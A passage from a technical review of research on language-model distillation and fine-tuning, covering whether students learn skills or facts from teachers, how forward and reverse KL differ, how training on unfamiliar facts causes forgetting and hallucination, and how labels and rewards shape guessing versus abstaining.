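In a follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) went further, concluding that fine-tuning on instructions adds neither knowledge nor skills. When they used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model's parameters, the model learned mainly how to begin a response and which stylistic words to use. Training all the parameters also damaged existing knowledge. The conclusion about skills has not held up well.

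### Skills can pass even from wrong examples

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports experiments that trained a student model on worked solutions to reasoning problems. In one version, all 4,600 training solutions ended in a wrong answer. In others, the researchers corrupted digits in the intermediate steps or removed words typical of reasoning. None of this reduced the student's accuracy much, but deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps reduced it far more.

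Since the content of many solutions was false, the student must have learned how to organize a solution. This is hard to call factual knowledge, or style, because it raises accuracy on problems with checkable answers. However, the student may already have known the necessary mathematics.

Tang and Yang built an artificial task to separate the two. Each fact in their experiment is a lookup table of 100 entries that gives a digit for every pair of digits. They filled the tables at random, so a model cannot work out one entry from the others and has to memorize each one. A question names a table and two four-digit numbers, and the model looks up each pair of digits in matching positions. With table 1, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 8495, because the table assigns 8 to the pair 1 and 5, 4 to the pair 2 and 6, and so on.

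The skill is combining lookups in the right order. In a *chain*, each step uses the result of the previous one, as in ((*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c*) ∘ *d*, where ∘ stands for a lookup. In a *branching tree*, such as (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ (*c* ∘ *d*), the model has to work out one branch, then another, and then retrieve the earlier result. The main tests used seven lookups on eight numbers.

There were 25 tables. Tang and Yang fine-tuned four base models, with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 20 of the tables and on chains. The resulting students could do chains with those tables but almost never answered a question about the other five tables or solved a tree. The researchers then gave copies of each student extra training to make teachers:

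| | Knows 20 tables | Knows all 25 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Can do chains | Control teacher | Fact teacher |
| Can do chains and trees | Skill teacher | Combined teacher |

The extra training worked as intended. With Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, the fact teacher correctly answered every question about the five new tables but solved only 0.6 percent of trees with unfamiliar shapes. The skill teacher solved every tree but had learned none of the new tables.

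Each teacher then trained a fresh copy of the original student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, using three passes over 20,000 prompts. The skill teacher's students solved 79.1 percent of trees whose shapes neither they nor the teacher had seen in training, compared with 0.7 percent for the control teacher's students. The fact teacher's students answered only 13.1 percent of questions about the new tables, and 0.5 percent of seven-step chains that used those tables at every step.

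The students had plenty of chances to learn the new facts. The five new tables hold 500 entries, and the average prompt required 2.8 lookup steps in them, with four digits each. Each entry therefore came up on average about 450 times per pass through the prompts, or more than 1,300 times in all.

Tang and Yang ran a similar test in natural language, with less decisive results. They collected 809 questions about events of 2026, which Qwen3-4B could not have seen in pretraining, and fine-tuned a teacher on the answers until it got 84.6 percent right. After reverse-KL distillation on the same questions, the student's score went from 11.3 to 9.6 percent, so it clearly had not learned the facts. With a mathematics teacher, the student's score on competition problems rose from 17.4 to 23.9 percent. That is 13 more problems solved out of 201, which is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with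 the much larger effect on trees.

### Why forward KL passes on facts and reverse KL mostly does not

To find out why so few facts passed to the student, Tang and Yang varied the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the new tables.

| Loss and source of text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, student's text | 11.0 | 33.0 |
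| Forward KL, student's text | 54.1 | 94.1 |
| Forward KL, teacher's text | 54.1 | 93.0 |

On facts, the direction of the KL made nearly all the difference, and it hardly mattered whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Switching from forward to reverse KL did not reduce Qwen3-4B's skill. It solved 76.4 percent of unfamiliar trees after forward KL and 76.8 percent after reverse KL. Letting the student write its own text helped somewhat with trees. A loss that mixes the two directions token by token did best on both, with 64.3 percent on facts and 86.4 percent on trees.

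Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, derive the reason. Training changes a score for each possible next token. Under forward KL, the push on a token's score is *q* − *p*, where *q* is the teacher's probability for the token and *p* the student's. Under reverse KL it is

*p* × (ln(*q*/*p*) + KL),

where KL is the current reverse KL between student and teacher. The factor *p* in front makes the push vanish when the student gives the token almost no probability.

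Suppose the teacher gives the right name a probability of 0.99, and the student considers a thousand names equally likely, so the right one has 0.001. Forward KL pushes the right name's score up with a strength of 0.99, and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.01. If the student already gives the right name 0.5, forward KL pushes with a strength of 0.49 and reverse KL with about 1.15. Reverse KL therefore pushes harder than forward KL on things the student half knows, but very weakly on things it does not know. This probably explains the success with trees, too. The next number to use in a tree is already in the text, so the student is likely to give it some probability from the start.

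Cho and colleagues tested this with a list that assigned a random code to each of 64 keys. Teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher had the list in its prompt, as *privileged context*. Students learned the codes much more slowly with reverse KL than with forward KL, whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. On the easiest codes, students trained with forward KL reached their final accuracy within 100 steps, while those trained with reverse KL were still improving after 400.

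With forward KL, recall of codes longer than a few dozen tokens collapsed when the student trained on its own text, but stayed near its ceiling when the student trained on the teacher's text. If the code is ABCD and the student's own answer starts with X, the rest of that answer gives it no practice in continuing from A, AB or ABC. The student therefore has to get the first symbol right before it can learn the second.

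The pattern held for real documents. Cho and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on questions about scientific and medical articles, then asked new questions without showing the article. One measure gives a full point if the model's first answer is right and less if a later answer is right. On the medical articles, Llama-3.1 scored 0.151 before training and 0.748 with the article in view. Training with reverse KL raised the score to between 0.309 and 0.324, depending on who wrote the text, and forward KL raised it to between 0.450 and 0.479. Reverse KL therefore taught some facts, enough to double the score. Cho and colleagues stress that they compared the methods after a fixed amount of training, and that their derivation concerns how fast a student learns a fact, not whether it can ever learn it.

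*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It describes using on-policy distillation to teach a model about natural disasters of 2025, which the model knew nothing about. The teacher was the same model with a relevant text in its prompt. The student got 89 percent of answers fully right, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that touched on the new facts only indirectly, the figures were 98 and 80 percent. The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, which removes most of the conflict.

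In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. At the end, the model answered 31 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 27 percent with forward KL. Distillation on text the teacher had written gave 13 percent, and direct fine-tuning on varied examples gave 46 percent. These scores depend on remembering old facts as well as learning new ones, so they don't overturn the finding about KL direction, but they do show that other factors matter too.

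O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model can learn a fact but barely be able to use it. After training on the same statement over and over, the model repeated the fact without answering the question in 26 to 28 percent of its answers. For instance, when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen, it might state the melting rule but miss that the vessel would melt. When the training set restated the fact in 24 different ways, the figure fell to 3 or 4 percent.

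### Wrong answers in the right format

When Tang and Yang's students lacked a fact, they still kept to the teacher's step-by-step format in every answer the researchers examined. They looked up a value at each step, passed it on to the next and closed with a final answer, but most of the values were wrong. In one case the student wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135.

This is what hallucination by imitation would look like on a small scale, but the experiment could not have shown anything else. Every training example ended in an answer, so the students had no examples of abstention to copy, and the scoring counted a missing answer as wrong. For the test on events of 2026, Tang and Yang report only the share of correct answers, so the remaining 90 percent could include some admissions of ignorance.

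When the students of the fact teacher had 32 attempts at each question about a new table, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose only from 13.1 to 15.7 percent. A student that knew three of the four digits and guessed the last one evenly would give the right answer within 32 attempts about 97 percent of the time, so such cases must have been rare. Either the students usually lacked several digits, or they had settled on a particular wrong one. Tang and Yang's training curves support the first explanation, because the students spread their probability over candidates they could not tell apart.

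### Which facts a student learns and which are left

The teacher in these experiments was certain of the missing facts. He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that real teachers are often unsure of them. *Mid-training* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict the next token, but on a smaller, better corpus. The student was OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were finished assistants from the same family with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The loss combined the ordinary log loss on the corpus with a KL term that pulled the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

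When He and colleagues trained a student from scratch, moderate forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When they started from a student already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and forward KL, the student scored 57.8 percent on grade-school mathematics problems, against 40.4 percent with ordinary training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 53.9 percent, against 56.7 percent with ordinary training. No setting of the loss, with forward or reverse KL, beat ordinary training on factual recall at this stage. Both experiments used the same mixture of data, so the difference must come from what the student had already learned.

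The researchers sorted factual questions into five equal groups by how sure the teacher was of the first token of the answer. They counted a fact as learned if the student's most probable first token was the first token of the correct answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67 percent of the facts the teacher was surest of and only 5 percent of those it was least sure of. The facts the student had not learned were mostly ones for which the teacher's predictions gave little information.

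For those facts, distillation roughly halved the push toward the right answer. Suppose the student gives the right token probability *p* and the teacher gives it *q*. With the two parts of the loss weighted equally, the push on that token is half of 1 − *p* from the corpus plus half of *q* − *p* from the teacher. If *p* is close to zero and *q* is 0.9, the total is about 0.95, almost as strong as with the corpus alone. If *q* is also close to zero, the total is about 0.5, nearly all of it from the corpus.

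To remedy this, He and colleagues had the student learn from the teacher only on the fifth of tokens where the teacher was most certain, and from the corpus everywhere else. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the average reasoning score rose from 26.1 to 44.7 percent, and factual recall ended one point below ordinary training. The gap in recall closed after the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

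Part of the pattern may reflect how common each fact is. The teacher and student come from the same model family, and both probably learned the facts that appear often in web text and missed the rare ones. A much larger teacher, or one from another family, could be sure of more of the facts a small student lacks. Still, when developers train a student on answers from a teacher like this one, some of the confident answers will be the teacher's guesses.

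### How far "style, not knowledge" holds

The slogan is right about the situation it came from, in which a small model is trained on a broad collection of text from a much stronger teacher. ChatGPT's students gained little factual knowledge because their training data seldom contained the answers to benchmark questions, and no loss function can teach a fact from text that does not contain it. The KL direction can't be the reason, because imitation already minimizes forward KL, the direction that teaches facts well.

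Imitation passes on facts when the training data covers them. Cho and colleagues trained students on 600 to 1,300 question-answer pairs about a single article. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, without access to token probabilities, raised Llama-3.1's score on new questions about research papers from 0.148 to 0.485, compared with 0.764 when the paper was in view. This targeted imitation covered a far narrower subject than trivia about all of Wikipedia. Unlike the Natural Questions result, the gain cannot come from answer format alone, because the students needed details that only the paper supplied.

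Soft labels may be an exception to the need for coverage. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teacher networks to memorize random data with no pattern to learn. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the data could often predict memorized items they had never seen, sometimes perfectly. The effect depended strongly on how much the researchers smoothed the probabilities, and random data is very different from facts about the world. But the result means that a teacher's probabilities can carry more of what it memorized than the accompanying text does. Gudibande and colleagues had only ChatGPT's text, so their experiment could not have detected this.

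The slogan is too strong when applied to skills. Students can learn to combine steps in new ways, and they apply the method to problems that were not in their training data.

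## What learning unfamiliar facts does to facts the model already knew

When a student does learn new facts from its teacher, it may lose facts it already had. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in an experiment whose design several later studies have copied. They first had to find out which facts their model knew before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in Wikidata, a public database, into short questions with answers. Because a base model only continues text, they placed four solved questions of the same kind before each question. They did this ten times with different solved questions, each time recording the model's greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170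 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example question | Correct answer | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
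| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The Unknown category contains the unfamiliar facts and makes up 36 percent of the dataset. The other three categories make up 24, 23 and 17 percent, in the order the table lists them.

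An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so this method can underestimate how well a model knows a fact. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. Of the other ten, six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference. After fine-tuning, no model got more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions right, which suggests that the method seldom labeled a known fact Unknown. A simpler method, asking the model whether the correct answer was true, was worse at identifying questions that the model would miss.

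### Varying the share of unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and answers. Every set covered the same 12 kinds of question, such as a person's birthplace or a region's capital, but the share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all. Each run lasted 50 *epochs*, or passes through the set, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. The people and places in the test questions never appeared in fine-tuning, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

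Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, and longer training widened the gap. A set with more Unknown facts also has fewer Known examples to learn from, which could also lower accuracy, so the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples did much worse than those trained without them, and the difference grew with the share of Unknown examples.

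But deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference at the point in training where each model did best. Models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Keeping the model from that peak, which is called *early stopping*, avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks that peak at different times.

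The damage was clearest when every training example came from a single category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
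| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

There were 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions, so the model trained on Unknown facts lost about 980 correct answers between early stopping and the end of training. Before fine-tuning, it had answered all of these questions correctly with all ten prompts.

Training worked best on facts the model partly knew. Training on these MaybeKnown facts raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9 percent, compared with 60.1 percent after training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the base model already has.

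### A formula for the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recorded, after every epoch of every run, how many examples the model had learned and how well it did on the test. They fitted a straight-line formula to these records:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 *K* − 8.3 *U*

Here *K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy.

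When a model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones in a set split evenly between the two, *K* is 0.5 and *U* is 0, so the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55 percent. Once it has learned the Unknown half too, *U* is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 40.55 − 4.15 = 36.4 percent, which more than cancels the gain from learning the Known half.

The measured scores for this set were 43.0 percent with early stopping and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The formula predicts the size of the fall almost exactly, though both its predictions are about 2.4 points too low. It is less accurate for a set made up entirely of Unknown facts, where it predicts 28.6 percent but the model scored 25.8.

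Learning unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that the training set did not include. For seven such kinds, the fitted formula for accuracy was 36.2 + 3.2 *K* − 3.0 *U*, so learning the Unknown half of a mixed set lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

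### What the experiment could not settle

The training answers came from Wikidata, whereas a teacher writes sentences or paragraphs that mix facts the student knows with facts it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data, consisting of 3,468 prompts from a public collection with answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into single claims and tested whether the base model Qwen3-4B could consistently recall them. It could recall about 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge, so a student would have to state about a fifth of them without reliably knowing them. They reproduced the harmful effect by varying only the share of known claims in the training data.

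Accuracy is also an indirect measure of hallucination because the models, like those in Tang and Yang's experiment, had no examples of abstention to learn from. Gekhman and colleagues argue that it is a good proxy for hallucination on facts the model used to know. No model could learn the test answers from its training set, so a model that scores lower must be failing on questions it could once answer. Accuracy is almost useless as a proxy on questions the model could never answer, because it is close to zero whether the model guesses or abstains.

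They also used only one model and did not determine whether it had lost the facts or still held them but could no longer produce them.

### Where the damage happens inside the model

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a small language model learned and forgot facts. They trained it from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which facts its training data contained. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each university is. Its accuracy then stayed level for a long time before it began to learn facts about individual people.

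During the level stretch, the model was forming the *attention* patterns that let it draw on the person's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses information from earlier tokens. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the level stretch disappeared.

Fine-tuning the model on new people then caused its performance on the original people to collapse within a few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on rarely seen people from the original set caused no collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

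Attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to the *feed-forward layers*, which process each token position separately and act somewhat like a lookup table from names to facts. A tiny network without attention, trained to memorize 8,192 random pairs, showed much the same behavior.

This collapse came earlier than in PaLM 2-S, which still answered 95.6 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping even when all its training facts were Unknown. Zucchet and colleagues' model was far smaller and was trained only on biographies, so the early collapse may not occur in models with broad pretraining.

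In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found changes in attention. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes (birth year, death year, major and university). When every training fact about one attribute was unfamiliar, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people whose details the model had learned. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions fell by less.

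The mixture within each attribute mattered more than the overall share of unfamiliar facts. Accuracy fell slowly at first as unfamiliar majors replaced familiar ones, provided some familiar majors remained in the training set, but even a small number of unfamiliar majors severely reduced accuracy when there were no familiar ones. Gekhman and colleagues could not have seen this in their mixed sets, because they kept the same share of Unknown facts in every kind of question.

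The model's attention to the person's name fell along with its accuracy. Dang and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, which greatly reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. On the real-world questions, accuracy improved under the penalty even though attention to the name fell even further, so weaker attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

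In another experiment, they trained a model on unfamiliar facts and finished with a batch of familiar ones, which made up 20 percent of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained on familiar facts alone, and more accurate than when the same examples came in random order. Accuracy also improved on attributes that the final batch did not cover. The batch could not have taught the model lost facts about those attributes, so the model must still have held at least some of the facts it had stopped producing.

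### Forgetting and over-generalization

A model can also apply a new fact where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted single odd texts into training. One claimed that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After this text had appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, the model completed a sentence about the color of polluted water by writing that it is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

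The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts and several families of models. The spread was strong in prompts on the same theme, such as colors, and much weaker in prompts about countries or jobs. A keyword spread if the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and hardly spread if the probability was higher. Rewriting the text or discarding the largest parameter updates cut the spread by 50 to 95 percent.

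Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found a similar drift when they used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B between 1 and 3,000 unfamiliar facts. When a few names were overrepresented in the training answers, the model began giving them as answers to other questions. It also became less likely to decline to answer. In almost every setting, more facts moved to a lower category of knowledge than to a higher one. Adding HighlyKnown facts to the training set reduced this loss of knowledge but slowed the learning of new facts. With 3,000 unfamiliar facts and ten HighlyKnown facts for each, the model learned only 48 percent of the unfamiliar facts in ten epochs.

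Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task, then measured its accuracy on variants of that task to see what kind of similarity lets the damage spread. The damage spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 18.8 percent on variants with nearly the same wording and the same meaning, by 16.6 percent on those with similar wording and a different meaning, and by only 6.7 percent on those with different wording and the same meaning.

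### Isolating the cause

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and another on the HighlyKnown facts alone. They then tested both on other HighlyKnown facts, so a wrong answer meant the model had lost an answer it used to give reliably.

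Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93 percent within two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and leveled off once the model had learned them all. The copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96 percent throughout. The result was similar for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which lost 11 to 12 points relative to copies trained only on known facts.

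Training only on known facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. In the same study, it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16 percent to 5 percent. In an earlier experiment, *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone, and about 21 percent of its HighlyKnown facts fell into a lower category. The figure for LLaMA3-8B was 14 percent. Some of this is noise, because a fact can change category when researchers repeat the test, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part to the training.

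Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the loss. The model might be running out of room for facts, it might be learning to answer regardless of what it knows, or new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had names with one or two of those pieces replaced by random ones, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

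| Invented names (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

After learning a million new facts about places, the model lost 39 points on facts it already knew when the places had name-like labels, and at most 4 when they had random identifiers. It learned all the new facts either way, so a lack of room can't explain the difference. A general habit of answering can't explain it either, because every training example rewarded an answer, whatever the name looked like. However, the experiment measured only the loss of known facts, so such a habit may still affect questions the model could never answer.

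To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that links each name to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, the score of an answer *y* for an old name changes by approximately

η × *g*(*y*) × ρ,

where η is the size of the training step, *g*(*y*) is how strongly the new fact favors *y*, and ρ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan. If the new places are in many different countries, the pushes partly cancel, but what remains grows with the number of new facts and their similarity to the old name. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when some other country's score overtakes Italy's.

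On this account, forgetting and over-generalization can be the same event, since a model that puts Milan in Greece has both lost the right answer and applied a newly learned one too widely. The account also fits Dang and colleagues' finding about wording, because the invented names resemble real ones only in their spelling.

The formula is rough, though. It implies that total damage depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity. With the similarities in the table, that product is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should have done more harm, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account, and the similarity they measured may not be the kind that matters most for recall.

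### Self-distillation as a fix

As a remedy, Kaplan and colleagues propose a form of distillation in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, just long enough to learn the question format, and freeze a copy. They then continue training on the full set, using the usual log loss plus the forward KL divergence from the copy's token probabilities to the student's.

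On an unfamiliar fact, the log loss favors the new answer, while the KL term favors the copy's old guesses. At the settings the researchers chose, the combined loss is lowest when the new answer gets somewhat more than half the probability. The new answer becomes the model's first choice, but the old guesses keep some probability.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
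|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and Unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same with LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |

Self-distillation kept most of the old facts and still taught nearly all the new ones. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is useful when developers want to teach only a format. Penalties that kept the parameters near their earlier values helped little. In the experiment with invented places, applying the KL term to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, whereas using 76 random tokens gave no protection. Protecting the old facts seems to require preserving the model's ranking of the plausible answers.

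The test closest to ordinary imitation used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers come from a larger OpenAI model. The base model correctly answered 82.0 percent of 229 questions about known facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 86.9 percent after three epochs and then fell to 79.5 by the fifth. With self-distillation it ended at 85.2 percent, and with attention-only training at 86.0. Self-distillation's final lead over ordinary fine-tuning was only 13 questions, and each method was run once. The two methods produced responses of about the same quality to general instructions. Neither self-distillation nor attention-only training required the developers to know which Alpaca answers contained unfamiliar facts.

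## Why the student guesses when it does not know

We can learn little from Gekhman and colleagues' accuracy scores about whether a model guesses or abstains on questions it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this choice directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that during fine-tuning a model learns one general guess for all the examples it can't relate to anything it knows, and gives that guess when a later question is unfamiliar.

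### The blind guess

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks who directed a certain film. If the base model knows the film, its parameters already connect the title to the director, and a small adjustment brings the name out. If it has never come across the film, there is no connection to strengthen, and memorizing the answer takes many passes through the data. The model can lower its loss much sooner by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to get. Kang and colleagues write the best prediction of this kind as

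*P*_unf(*y*) = arg min_*P* Σᵢ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. Here *s*ᵢ is what the training supplies for example *i* (a target answer in imitation, a reward in reinforcement learning), and *L* is the loss. The formula picks a single probability distribution over answers, the one with the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar examples together. The question does not appear in it, which is why Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess".

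With the log loss, the blind guess matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. This is the extreme case of Gao's marginalization sum. A student that knows a little about small-town theaters can favor some opening years over others, but a student that knows nothing about them can only follow the overall frequencies of its training answers.

### Skewing the answers to unfamiliar questions

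Kang and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, first with MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D. They gave the base model a few solved examples and recorded its log loss on the correct letter of each new question. A question counted as unfamiliar if the loss was above 0.36, meaning the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.7. Half of the fine-tuning examples were familiar and half unfamiliar.

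Researchers compared two fine-tuning sets of multiple-choice questions. In both, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one set, but in the other, skewed set, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar questions, a model that gives each letter 25 percent has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the skewed set, a model can halve that to 0.69 by giving B and C 50 percent each, without learning anything about the subject.

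Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even set moved toward 25 percent for each letter, and the one trained on the skewed set moved toward 50 percent each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

### The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed differently

The second test used TriviaQA, whose questions call for short written answers. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong, so the model could occasionally answer some unfamiliar questions correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different labels.

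| Labeling | Familiar training questions | Unfamiliar training questions | Behavior on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answer | True answer | Mostly wrong answers |
| Targeted abstention | True answer | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| Random abstention | Mixture | Mixture | Mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" |

The random labeling is the important control. It had as many "I don't know" labels as the targeted labeling, but the researchers assigned them at random, without regard to what the model knew. How likely the resulting model was to abstain did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was. If models learned to abstain just from seeing the phrase often enough, the two labelings would have produced similar models.

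The log loss explains the difference. Suppose a third of the labels are "I don't know". If they are assigned at random, the loss is lowest when the model gives abstention a probability of one third on every question, including those it could answer. If they are assigned to exactly the third of questions that are unfamiliar to the model, the loss is lowest when it always abstains on those and never on the rest. The choice between answering and abstaining adds an average of 0.64 nats per question to the loss in the random set, and nothing in the targeted set if the model can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning therefore rewards a model for using whatever sense it has of its own knowledge, but only when the labels match that knowledge.

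TriviaQA tests the formula less strictly than MMLU does. A model that guessed blindly would sometimes answer "In what year?" with a person's name. Kang and colleagues sorted the answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so their experiment supports the claim that the model chooses blindly between answering and abstaining. When it does guess, its answer probably still depends on the question.

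### Rewards that favor guessing or abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever behavior earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. For MMLU, they added a fifth option, E, for declining to answer.

A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. That is better than the −3 for abstaining under the harsher scheme and worse than the 0 under the milder one. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an average reward of 5*p* − 3. Under the harsher scheme, this is higher than the reward for abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, so guessing on a TriviaQA question is better than abstaining even with a one-in-twenty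 chance of being right. Under the milder scheme, *p* must be above 0.6 for answering to be better.

On familiar questions, both kinds of trained model favored the correct answer. As questions became less familiar, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more often, and those that lost nothing abstained more often.

If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, a model that maximizes its expected reward abstains when its chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ), according to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). Kang and colleagues' milder scheme sets λ to 1.5, so the threshold is 0.6. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice of λ = 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are.

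### Reward models that cannot check the facts

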